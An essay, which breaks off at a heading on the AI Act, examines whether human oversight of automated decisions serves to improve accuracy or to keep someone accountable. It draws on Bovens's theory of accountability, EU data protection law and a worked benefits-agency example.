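# Human oversight of automated decisions as a way to keep someone accountable

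## Two reasons to keep a person in an automated decision

Human oversight of automated decisions is any arrangement in which a person can check, approve, change or stop what an automated system does. Benefits offices, banks, hospitals and armed forces have such arrangements, and some laws require them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee any AI system that the Act classes as high-risk (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026).

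People may want human oversight for two different reasons. The quality purpose is to have a person catch the machine's mistakes, so that decisions are more accurate, fairer or safer. The accountability purpose is to have somebody answer for the decision afterwards, to the claimant, a court or a newspaper, whether or not human review improved it. The distinction often doesn't matter, but a reviewer, meaning the person who checks or approves individual outputs, can serve one purpose and fail the other. Anyone writing the reviewer's job description, or deciding whether the job should exist, may reach a different answer depending on which purpose they start from.

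### Automated decisions and the people around them

A decision is automated when a computer system's output makes or largely settles it, so many automated decisions still have a person at the end. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Citing this case, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argued in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. As Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) read the ruling in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic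 AI*, the credit score was itself the decision because the lender adopted it and added nothing. Automated decisions can come from simple technology, such as a benefits rule programmed decades ago, as well as from a neural network.

According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a person can override the system's output, disregard it, or suspend the system. When they can do so depends on their position in the process, and Darapaneni and colleagues describe the usual positions.

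A person "in the loop" approves each decision before it takes effect. This is the tightest and slowest form of control, and under a heavy caseload the person ends up approving decisions without properly checking them. A person "on the loop" watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, as staff do with fraud alerts. This saves labour but requires sustained attention, which people are bad at. A person "over the loop" sets the system's objectives and reviews the totals. One manager can oversee millions of decisions but will learn late, or never, that the system has wronged a particular applicant.

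Large organisations tend to combine these forms of oversight. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital radiologist may correct an AI-written report on one patient, while a developer watches for a slow decline in the system's performance across many patients and a compliance officer orders retraining in response to patients' complaints. When there are too many cases to review individually, reviewers may check a sample after the decisions are made. The EDPS points out that errors in unsampled cases can then go unnoticed, and that the people affected have no obvious route to redress.

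Where the person is placed in the process also determines what they could later explain. A manager who sets a welfare system's thresholds and reads its monthly figures can answer for the thresholds, but she can't say why the system turned down a particular widower in March. If a person is included so that someone can answer him, that person must have had some involvement in his case.

### What accountability consists of

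People use the word "accountability" for nearly anything they approve of in an institution. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) proposed a narrower meaning, which much later work on algorithms has adopted. Accountability in this sense is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

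The forum is whoever has standing to ask for an explanation, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional tribunal, or sometimes a journalist. The actor can be one official or a whole agency. Bovens adds two conditions, neither of which a press release meets: the actor must feel obliged to come forward, and the explanation must go to a specific forum that can argue back.

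When Bovens wrote, some scholars thought that reporting and debate were enough for accountability. He insisted that consequences must also be possible, even if they never follow, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints against public bodies, often cannot punish anyone but can still be very good at getting wrongs put right. Consequences in his sense range from fines and dismissal to the discomfort of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

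This definition is useful mostly for what it excludes. Publishing a system's error rates is transparency, which may help a forum do its work but doesn't oblige anyone to explain anything. Control is also different, because an agency can steer its staff with orders, budgets and targets without asking them to justify what they did. A name in a log file is not enough either. If no one may question the person named, or if nothing could happen to that person whatever the reply, the agency has a record of who clicked but no accountability relation.

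Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applied much the same definition to AI systems and concluded that in too many cases we cannot question them, enter into a discussion with them or sanction them. Whether we can question them has become less clear-cut, since a language model will readily produce an explanation on request, but it is much harder to say what would count as a consequence for it. So we look for the actor among people and organisations rather than in the machine itself.

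Many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation, and an outsider can seldom tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to cope with it. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, or it can call the person at the top, who answers for everyone below. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which he thinks is rarely fair. Or it can judge each individual on their own contribution, which he considers morally the most adequate. Putting a named reviewer on every case looks like this last approach, and it spares the forum from working out who did what. But it is only as fair as the reviewer's contribution is real, and judging that requires the idea of blame.

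### Blame and liability

Philosophers usually set two conditions for being blameworthy, or deserving moral blame: one about control and one about knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that, on one standard view of control, the person must have been able to do otherwise. The experience of job advisers in Polish employment offices shows how a worker can fail to meet this condition. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, and the advisers had formal authority to change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade them to use that authority. Advisers under those managers were formally able to override the algorithm but risked trouble if they did.

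The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a gym wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him for the fall. To be blameworthy, he would plausibly have to know what he was doing, that there was something wrong with it, what might result, and (more controversially) that he had an alternative.

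Ignorance isn't always an excuse. If a sign above the button said what it did and John didn't bother to read it, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for his ignorance and that it doesn't fully excuse him. Some hold that a person is to blame only if he consciously realised at some point that he was doing wrong, perhaps when he skipped the sign. Others think it is enough that he believed this at the back of his mind, or could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

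A reviewer can be in either of John's positions. If she confirms a refusal because of a risk score, and the claimant's medical letters are in a file that her screen doesn't show, she is like the John who pressed what he took for a light switch. She is like the John who ignored the sign if she could have opened the file but didn't feel like it. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for blame and nobody meets both conditions.

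Liability, by contrast, is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm, and it can exist without fault. Makers of hazardous materials can owe compensation for harm their products cause even if they did nothing wrong, and in the 1990s the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum argued for treating software developers the same way, as Trystan Goetze recounts in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

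These ideas overlap and are easily confused. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which applies Bovens's scheme to machine learning, treats being blameworthy for a harm as almost always sufficient for being an accountable actor. That seems right, but a person can also be accountable without being to blame. A minister may have to explain a clerk's blunder to parliament without having known of it or been able to prevent it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) goes further and treats liability as a sub-concept of accountability. But compensation can be paid without anyone giving an account of the decision. An insurer can settle a claim under a no-fault rule, and the claimant may never hear from anyone why the decision went as it did.

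### The two purposes come apart

Recent guidance mostly treats oversight as a way to improve decisions. Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Read literally, that definition excludes a reviewer who signs off on decisions conscientiously but doesn't improve them. Yet the same document lists accountability, along with quality and reliability, among the things that "effective" oversight should enhance, as though improving one always improved the others.

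Goetze gives a different reason on the Blog of the APA. He argues that even a very accurate system will sometimes err, and that someone needs to be accountable when it does. On this view, the case for keeping a person doesn't depend on the error rate. However, according to a 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, it is unclear whether a human's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic.

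An invented example shows how much the two purposes can differ. Suppose a benefits agency's system grants or refuses 10,000 claims and gets 4% of them wrong, so 400 decisions are wrong and 9,600 are correct. The agency then hires a reviewer to check every case. She corrects a quarter of the errors, or 100, but wrongly reverses 1.5% of the correct decisions, or 144.

| | System alone | System with reviewer |
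|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the system and still standing | 400 | 300 |
| Errors introduced by the reviewer | 0 | 144 |
| Total wrong decisions | 400 | 444 |
| Decisions with a named person behind them | 0 | 10,000 |

The reviewer has made the agency less accurate, even if she is careful. She upholds 98.5% of the correct decisions she reviews, but there are so many of them that the 1.5% she wrongly overturns outnumber the errors she catches.

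The general rule takes a line of algebra. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. Per decision, she removes *c* × *e* errors and adds *r* × (1 − *e*). Review therefore improves accuracy only if

*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*).

With the agency's figures, the right-hand side is 0.015 × 0.96, or 0.0144. Dividing by the error rate of 0.04 gives 0.36, so the reviewer would have to catch more than 36% of the errors to reduce the total number of errors, and she catches 25%. Put another way, the agency makes 24 correct decisions for every wrong one, so she must be more than 24 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one, and she is about 17 times as likely.

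A better system makes her task harder. If the error rate fell to 1%, there would be 100 errors and 9,900 correct decisions. At her usual rate she would wrongly change nearly 149 of the correct ones, so she would do net harm even if she caught every error. At an error rate of 10%, the same reviewer would cut 1,000 errors to 885. But the EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. Checking every decision is therefore hard to justify on quality grounds, whether the system makes few errors or many, unless the reviewer almost never changes a correct decision.

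The agency might not notice any of this. The EDPS suggests tracking indicators such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. With 100 errors caught and 244 overrides, this reviewer would look diligent, even though 59% of those overrides were mistakes.

The rule counts all errors alike, but a wrongful refusal may leave a family without rent money, while a wrongful payment costs the agency a modest sum. If the errors the reviewer removes are on average more than 1.44 times as harmful as the ones she adds, she reduces harm even though the number of errors rises. The rule also assumes that reversing a wrong decision makes it right, which is true for a yes-or-no decision but may not be when the agency has to set an amount.

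None of this affects the accountability purpose. A refused claimant who asks which official decided her case can now be given a name, whereas before the agency added a reviewer, no official had decided it. If the agency has also set up the rest of what Bovens describes, a tribunal can call the reviewer, ask for her reasons, find them inadequate and make sure that consequences follow. That holds for all 10,000 decisions, including the 144 that the reviewer got wrong herself. But 44 more people get the wrong decision than if the agency had left the system alone, so the agency has to weigh accountability against those extra errors.

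## The argument that someone must answer

An agency weighing accountability against 44 extra errors needs a reason to value accountability. People who want human oversight often give that reason in one sentence, such as "you can't punish a computer", which leaves out most of the steps. The full argument is roughly as follows.

1. When a decision seriously affects someone, somebody must answer for it, by explaining it to people who can question the explanation and impose consequences.
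2. A machine can't answer in this sense, and nobody can punish it.
3. Unless some person has to answer, the organisation using the machine can hide behind it.
4. So an identifiable person must stand behind each such decision.
5. This is so even if that person doesn't make the decisions any more accurate.

### The steps one at a time

Most people would agree that someone must answer for a serious decision, such as refusing a loan, but nobody expects an official to account for a cash machine that won't pay out more than a customer's limit. On the Blog of the APA, Goetze describes what an applicant can do when a human adviser refuses her a loan. She can ask for the adviser's reasons and, if they are bad, say so to the adviser or, more safely, complain to the adviser's supervisor or a regulator. The bank may have to answer as well.

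The claim that a machine can't answer for a decision is disputed. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, calls it "pretty silly", because we already treat computers more harshly than any worker would tolerate. People routinely throw away old computers because a replacement could do each task half a second faster, but no employer would kill a worker for that reason. Masley is right about control, since an agency can inspect, correct or scrap a program far more freely than it could a clerk. But scrapping a program only prevents further mistakes. That serves the quality purpose, and still leaves the refused applicant with no justification and nobody who has to give her one.

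The worry that people will hide behind an automated system is clearest when many parties contributed to the outcome. In April 2024 a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist while the driver was looking at a phone. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, lists the driver, the company, the road-safety regulator and the software's creators as candidates for blame. Each can blame the others. Guy Pearce, a consultant interviewed for the article, concludes that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". A benefits agency that buys its system from a developer is in a similar position. But involving a person in the decision doesn't necessarily stop anyone hiding, because an organisation can hide behind an employee as well as behind a computer.

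The weakest step in the argument is from "somebody must answer" to "a person must stand behind each decision". If the machine can't answer, someone else has to, but that could be the agency as a body, its director, or an appeals officer who looks only at disputed cases. The argument needs the extra premise that an organisation can't properly answer for a particular decision unless an individual took part in making it. People who make the argument rarely state this premise, let alone defend it.

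None of the earlier steps relies on accuracy, so it follows fairly easily that someone must still answer for decisions when human oversight doesn't improve them. That duty may still lapse if the decisions get much worse. It is easy to overlook this limit and conclude that accountability is worth any number of errors.

### Where the argument comes from

*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces rules against fully automated decisions to sections 2 and 3 of the French data protection act of 1978. Hardly any other countries had such rules until the European Community adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15 of the Directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and rested on an evaluation of the person, such as their creditworthiness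 or performance at work.

A rule of this kind keeps a machine from being the only decision-maker. Lawmakers could want a person involved to improve decisions, to have somebody answer for them, or for some other reason, and we can't tell which from the rule alone.

The best-known statement of the accountability argument appears in a photograph of a typed page. It gives as its reason that "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". People usually attribute the page to IBM training material from 1979, but its origin is uncertain. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects what anyone seems to know about it. Someone reportedly found the page among their father's work papers. An anonymous Twitter account, apparently the first to share it, posted it in February 2017, on the 17th according to Book and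 Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023). The account's owner later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019.

Jonty Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives to trace the page, but an archivist searched several times and couldn't find it. This is only weak evidence of a fake, because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The only evidence that the page is genuine is one photograph and the word of the person who posted it. Bonderud's article on IBM's own website opens with the line and credits an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but it gives no further source, so it doesn't confirm that the page is genuine. We can safely cite the line as a saying that has circulated since 2017, but not as evidence of what IBM taught its managers in 1979.

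Even if the page is genuine, its conclusion differs from the one above. Whoever typed it wanted to keep computers out of management decisions altogether. People who now quote it in favour of human oversight usually want the computer to keep doing most of the work, with a person added.

The European texts are much better documented. The European Commission (1990) explained its first proposal for the Directive in a communication that CIPIL, a law centre at Cambridge, dates to 13 September 1990. According to Bygrave, who quotes the passage, the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that powerful institutions with extensive files would decide from a person's "data shadow" alone, leaving the person no influence over the outcome. This concern is about being heard, so an agency could meet it by letting claimants put their case before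 it decides, even if no official had to answer for the decision afterwards.

Two years later, in the explanatory text to its amended proposal, the Commission came closer to the modern argument. It warned that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". The warning applied to private firms as well as to officials. The Commission's examples included an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test, and a bank that scores loan applicants. The bank could grant loans automatically on a good score but might have to delay a refusal until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case.

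Bygrave reads the passage as a fear that people would investigate and decide less, and would accept the machine's results automatically. In this sense, "responsibilities" means tasks rather than blame. If a bank clerk stops doing these tasks, decisions may get worse and there may be nobody who can explain them, so the passage supports both purposes without separating them. In another article of the same proposal, the Commission put the duty to pay for damage on the "controller", the organisation in charge of the data, and not on the clerk.

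The danger that the Commission described in 1992 also arises only when a person is already in the chain, because it involves a decision-maker who has the authority to disagree with the computer but doesn't use it. Adding a person can't fully remedy that. Like the EDPS later, Bygrave would still treat a decision as automated if someone signed it but nobody had actively assessed the computer's result, so a signature alone wouldn't take the decision outside Article 15.

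### Two grounds for human intervention

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has since replaced the 1995 Directive, and its Article 22 contains a revised version of the old rule. The legal scholars Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert have made the most direct case for reading that rule in terms of accountability. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022), they write that the main reason for having a person intervene is oversight that holds humans accountable. In a companion article, *When GDPR-principles blind each other* (de Hert and Lazcoz, 2022), they argue that EU lawmakers put accountability, rather than transparency, at the core of the GDPR's principles.

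Lazcoz and de Hert find two grounds for human intervention and trace both to the fear of abdication in the Commission's 1992 text. One is that citizens must be able to contest a decision. They compare a person judged by an automated system to Joseph K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who faces an authority that won't reason with him. Such a person needs someone on the other side who can listen and reconsider if he is to influence the outcome. On this ground, human intervention is only a means of securing the right to contest.

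They are sceptical about how much that right will help, because many people don't have the means to fight a decision. They cite an argument by Reuben Binns, who studies automated decisions, that relying on complaints favours people who already have resources. It also leaves some mistakes undetected, because someone who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to complain.

The other ground, which Lazcoz and de Hert think scholars usually forget, is the organisation's control over its own decisions. If a bank lets its scoring system decide and nobody at the bank knows whether the results are lawful or fair, the bank has given up control that the law expects it to keep. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the core idea of accountability as having an accountable person who takes and keeps control, and can prove it with evidence such as documents and impact assessments.

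The "person" in that description is the controller. For an automated decision, this is normally the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. So on the ground that Lazcoz and de Hert consider more important, the bank or the agency must answer, and its reviewers help it stay in control. The other ground, the citizen's ability to contest, requires somebody who can reconsider a case on request. Neither ground requires a named individual behind every decision. Lazcoz and de Hert also observe that the GDPR gives people no right to learn who the human in the loop was.

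### Whether accountability is only a way to reduce errors

The director of the benefits agency might say that a person should answer for refusals because people take more care when they may have to explain themselves. This is a sensible reason, but if the threat of blame matters only because it prevents mistakes, then accountability is a means to better decisions, and the agency should judge it by the error rate. On this view, the reviewer who added 44 errors failed at her only purpose, and there is no separate benefit of accountability to weigh against those errors.

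Lazcoz and de Hert support this objection, perhaps more than they intended, because their explanation of why accountability calls for human intervention is mostly about the quality of decisions. They say that people can catch spurious correlations, prevent discrimination and reduce false positives. They would call the intervention meaningful when the controller can show that its overseers contribute to lawful, fair and accurate processing.

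One reply is that we owe something to the person harmed, whatever the effect on future decisions. If the agency wrongly refuses a widow's claim the day before it shuts the system down for good, and the reviewer retires the same evening, explaining the refusal won't make this reviewer more careful or this system more accurate. Most people would still think the agency owes her an explanation and an apology. A sceptic could say that explaining decisions is a generally useful habit and that we have just become attached to it. Perhaps so, but one could say the same about keeping promises, and few people conclude that a promise to a dying friend isn't binding.

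The reply based on democratic control depends less on such intuitions. An error rate compares decisions with a standard that somebody chose. Suppose the agency's rules count rent from a lodger as income, and the system correctly applies them to refuse a family's claim. The agency will record no error. The family may still think the rule is unjust or even illegal, and Lazcoz and de Hert point out that an accurate output can violate fundamental rights. If nobody has to explain such refusals to a court or a parliament, voters will find it hard to discover what the rule does to people, or to punish those who keep it in place. Here people need accountability to dispute what counts as a correct decision, so it can't be merely a way of getting more decisions right.

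These replies are enough to distinguish the two purposes, but they give less support for having a reviewer. The family's complaint is against whoever wrote the rule about lodgers, and the reviewer had no say in that rule. The head of the agency could give the widow her explanation, if someone had properly investigated what went wrong.

### The people who bear the extra errors

If accountability has a value of its own, the agency may be tempted to accept harm to claimants for the sake of it. In the example, the reviewer wrongly changed 144 correct decisions. Some of those claimants lost money that the system would have given them, and it would be hard to tell one of them that she lost it so that a named person could be accountable for her case. The example is invented, but *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) also reports that human involvement made automated decision-making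 less accurate, while increasing its uptake.

A defender of the reviewer could say that mistakes are easier to correct when somebody has to answer for them. Suppose claimants can't challenge the system when it decides alone but can challenge the reviewer's decisions. Without the reviewer, 400 errors stand. With her there are 444, but the agency ends up with fewer errors if appeals correct more than 44 of them, or about 10%. The share needed is actually higher, for the reason Binns gives. If half of the errors are wrongful refusals and nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour, appeals would have to correct more than 44 of the 222 wrongful refusals, or about 20%.

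This might happen, but the defence again relies on the number of errors, when accountability was supposed to justify review regardless of that number. The comparison is also unfair, because the agency could allow appeals against the system's decisions without first having a reviewer check every case. If the same share of errors then came to light, fewer would remain, because there would be 400 to begin with instead of 444.

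It seems better to admit the loss and ask whether people could reasonably accept it. We accept some inaccuracy for the sake of fair procedure. A criminal court may throw out reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally, even though a guilty person may go free. The reviewer raises a claimant's risk of a wrong decision from 4% to 4.44%, and in return she can demand reasons from a person who took part in her case. Someone who didn't yet know how her claim would turn out might well agree to that. She would be less likely to agree if the risk doubled, or if the decision concerned treatment for a dangerous infection.

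It is reasonable to keep a person involved in automated decisions for the sake of accountability when accuracy stays the same or falls a little, and the mistakes can be corrected. But an agency can't rely on this argument unless it has measured how much accuracy it is giving up. It should also check whether it could get the same accountability without the extra errors.

### Whether an organisation can answer by itself

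In Bovens's account, a forum can hold an organisation accountable without identifying the individual at fault. When the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after a software failure, the inquiry board spread responsibility across several functions in the launcher's development, design and implementation rather than blaming one engineer. Nobody had fully understood what could happen if a piece of software kept running after lift-off. The public probably learned more from this inquiry than it would have from a search for the programmer at fault.

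Lazcoz and de Hert write that individuals may be "an erratic and uncertain safeguard" and suggest that a check on the institution may be wiser. One of their reasons is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. If a reviewer agrees with the system about one claimant, we can't tell whether she checked the file or deferred to the score. To find out, somebody has to examine the pressures on reviewers and how they behave over many cases.

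They therefore want deployers to use data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires for many automated decisions. In an assessment, the deployer describes what it plans to do with people's data, why this is necessary, what the risks are and how it will deal with them. It should also record how much people are involved in the decisions and at what stage. Lazcoz and de Hert want the deployer to keep evaluating that involvement over time. This lets the agency answer for its system, which no individual reviewer could do.

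A claimant could object that an impact assessment won't tell her why she lost her benefit. Lazcoz and de Hert mention that in 2018 France's Constitutional Council linked human intervention to the ability to explain to people, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the processing worked. Pearce's worry about shared accountability also applies, because an agency can publish an excellent assessment and still pass a complainant from one department to another until she gives up.

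To meet this reply, the agency must have someone who is able and obliged to take up an individual case. That person needn't have approved the original decision. An appeals officer can open the file, find out what the system relied on, tell the claimant whether the refusal was justified, and change it if it wasn't. The officer can't report what the original decision-maker was thinking. But if the system decided alone, there was no such thinking to report, and if a reviewer confirmed the refusal because the score was high, the reviewer could explain little beyond the score itself.

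Things are different when a decision calls for judgement about a particular person. Lazcoz and de Hert quote Robbins and Henschke, who argue that restricting someone's rights, for example by putting them on a no-fly list, is a moral decision and that only a human can accept moral responsibility for it. Finnish law similarly lets public bodies automate only decisions that involve no case-by-case discretion. When a decision does involve discretion, someone has to exercise it, and it makes sense to insist that this person can later explain how they did so.

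For decisions of that kind, "a person must stand behind each decision" does follow from "somebody must answer". The inference is much weaker for thousands of routine calculations. An agency can answer as a body for the rules and thresholds behind those, and employ officers with the power to reopen any case. As long as it does both in practice, it is hard to see what a claimant loses because no person approved the decision in her case.

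### What being human adds

EU lawmakers have nonetheless made a human in the loop their main safeguard against the risks of automation, as a contributor to Verfassungsblog noted in 2025. Ida Koivisto, a professor of public law at the University of Helsinki, has questioned why. Universiteit Leiden's *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026), an account of a lecture she gave, explains her term for the people in these laws, "new humans". They are abstract figures rather than real office-holders such as civil servants. In Koivisto's view, their authority comes simply from not being machines, whereas a civil servant's comes from education, status or profession.

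Koivisto also points out that European law lets people object to certain decisions made by machines alone but gives them no comparable right to avoid a decision made by a human, even though humans get tired and hungry and have their own prejudices. She concludes that the preference for humans rests more on suspicion of technology and on the roles people have traditionally held than on humans making better decisions.

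This is a serious criticism if lawmakers want human oversight to improve the quality of decisions. But someone who wants oversight for accountability can accept nearly all of the criticism, because the accountability argument never depended on humans deciding better. The appeal to traditional roles is also easier to defend than it sounds. Over a long time, states have built disciplinary procedures, appeals and parliamentary questions around the roles of officials, and officials answer for what they do through them.

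But those means come with the office, and being human isn't enough to have them. The loan adviser in Goetze's example can answer to the applicant because she knows the case and has a supervisor and a regulator above her. A temporary worker whose job is to click "confirm" may have no access to the file. Koivisto herself has warned, in an article that Lazcoz and de Hert cite, that human mediation can make an automated decision seem more legitimate while conveying less truth about how the system reached it. A kind and patient caseworker who doesn't know why the score was high may leave a claimant wrongly feeling that somebody has answered her.

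## Finding out which purpose a rule serves

That patient caseworker has done her job if she was there to make a refusal easier to bear, but not if she was there to answer for it. Few rules on human oversight make clear which purpose they serve, so people applying them usually have to infer it from the stated aim (if there is one), the powers the rule gives the overseer, and who can question the overseer afterwards.

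### Nine jobs for a person in the loop

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticizes policymakers who want a human involved for rarely explaining what that human is supposed to do. It describes nine possible roles. The list isn't meant to be complete, and one person often fills several roles at once.

- Corrective: the person improves the decisions, by catching errors, countering bias or allowing for facts the system doesn't have. A doctor might disregard a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion because her patient is a Jehovah's Witness.
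- Resilience: the person takes over or shuts the system down when it fails, like a pilot whose autopilot has put the plane into a dive.
- Justificatory: the person gives reasons for the decision, so that those affected can accept it or know how to contest it.
- Dignitary: the person's involvement shows respect for someone whom a machine would treat as an object.
- Accountability: the person bears the liability or censure for what the system does.
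- Stand-in: the person's presence shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it helps.
- Friction: the person slows the system down, for instance by having to approve each trade on a market where computers trade at high speed.
- Warm body: the person keeps a job.
- Interface: the person helps others use the system, like a tax adviser who enters a client's details into a program and explains the result.

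The corrective and resilience roles serve the quality purpose. Most of the others don't require the person to improve anything. Crootof and colleagues point out that a regulator may want a human in the loop without caring about performance, or even in order to reduce it, as in the friction role. How well the person contributes is largely irrelevant to the warm-body role, and the public may be harmed as a result. Protecting doctors' jobs is less attractive if the protected doctors injure more patients, and keeping truck drivers at the wheel could cause more accidents.

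### The accountability role in detail

Lawmakers who fear that people will hide behind algorithms may add a person to the process so that somebody is legally liable, morally responsible or otherwise accountable. Crootof and colleagues also mention two less respectable motives. Powerful people, who may include regulators too close to the industry, may want a human they can pressure. An organisation or developer may simply want someone to blame. Their example of blame-shifting is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which they say returns control to the driver milliseconds before a crash, allowing Elon Musk to claim that it has technically never been on during an accident.

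In their view, it can be legitimate to hold the person responsible if he or she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A doctor who is free to reject a recommendation from diagnostic software may meet that standard. But people also assign responsibility to humans who couldn't have affected the outcome. Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Elish calls the person a "moral crumple zone" when taking the blame also protects somebody else, such as the people who designed, bought or deployed the system. The doctor and the liability sponge have the same formal role, so we can tell them apart only by looking at what each was able to do.

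The accountability role is narrower than accountability as Bovens defines it. Crootof and colleagues describe the role in terms of liability and censure, and they put giving reasons under the justificatory role. A person could therefore fill the accountability role by paying a fine without explaining anything, which wouldn't meet Bovens's definition. Someone who wants human oversight to keep a person accountable should check that a rule provides for both roles.

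The roles also require different powers. Crootof and colleagues explain that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who justifies decisions needs insight into how the machine reached them but not the power to change them. They suggest that "mere powerless presence" may be enough for a liability sponge.

### Two questions to ask about a rule

Nine roles are too many to keep in mind when reading a statute. Two questions do most of the work of separating the quality purpose from the accountability purpose:

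1. The accuracy test: would we still want the rule if the machine made fewer errors than any person?
2. The answerability test: would we still want the rule if the person never changed an outcome but always had to answer for it?

The accuracy test identifies rules that exist to improve decisions. If we would drop the radiologist if a radiology program were perfect, we wanted the radiologist for quality. But a machine that makes fewer errors than any person could still benefit from a human check, if the person noticed the kind of mistake it makes. So when we apply the test, we should also assume that human review adds at least as many errors as it removes.

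A rule that survives this test must serve some other purpose, though not necessarily accountability. Crootof and colleagues suggest that we might keep human judges in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than any judge, because of the defendant's dignity and the need to give reasons. Because a missile has no dignity to respect, they see no such reason to have a person choose which incoming missiles an automated defence system shoots down.

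The answerability test further narrows down which purpose a rule serves. If a reviewer never changes an outcome, a rule meant only to correct errors fails, because the reviewer catches none. A rule meant to give claimants a second chance also fails, because no claimant would ever succeed. A rule meant to keep someone accountable can pass, although it may be very unfair to the person who has to answer for the decisions.

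A rule meant to protect jobs can pass both tests even if its purpose isn't accountability. A law that keeps drivers in automated trucks to protect their jobs would still protect those jobs if the trucks drove better than the drivers and the drivers never touched the wheel. If there is no forum, meaning nobody with the standing to question the drivers about what the truck did, the law probably isn't there to make them answer for it.

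Neither test can show what lawmakers intended. Several governments may vote for the same sentence for different reasons, and politicians may give a popular reason instead of their own. It is best to apply the tests to the operative words and treat speeches and press releases as weaker evidence.

### Data protection: a chance to be heard

Article 22 of the GDPR, which replaced the 1995 rule, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must still offer at least "the right to obtain human intervention" and a way for people to express their point of view and contest the decision.

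The article doesn't state an aim, but it does fairly well on the accuracy test because it has no exemption for accurate systems. A lender that proved its score predicts defaults better than any loan officer would still need one of the three exceptions before refusing people on the score alone.

Article 22 does badly on the answerability test. If every bank employed an official who explained each refusal and took the blame for it but never reversed one, the right to contest a refusal would be worth very little. The wording mainly protects people's chance to influence decisions about themselves, which is closer to the dignitary and justificatory roles than to the accountability role. Crootof and colleagues quote Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who also associate human oversight in data protection law with dignity. Lazcoz and de Hert's reading of Article 22 in terms of accountability is still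 defensible, but it relies heavily on the rest of the GDPR, which makes the controller answerable for its use of personal data in general.

The EU's Digital Services Act provides a more limited second chance. A platform may let software remove a user's post, but it must involve "appropriately qualified staff" when the user complains. On Verfassungsblog, Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto doubt whether human review at that stage is enough to undo the harm of a wrongful removal. Their doubt is again about outcomes, and the platform wouldn't resolve it by having someone apologise.

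In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and warned in a separate paper (EDRi, 2026) that changing the contract exception would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

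Member states seem to have had doubts too. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which covers the GDPR changes, went to national delegations on 20 February. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the first compromise text no longer contained the change to Article 22.

The choice between the two wordings affects participation more than accountability. The bank has to answer for its refusals either way, but under the Commission's wording, more customers would deal with a person only after the automated decision, if at all.

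### The AI Act: preventing harm

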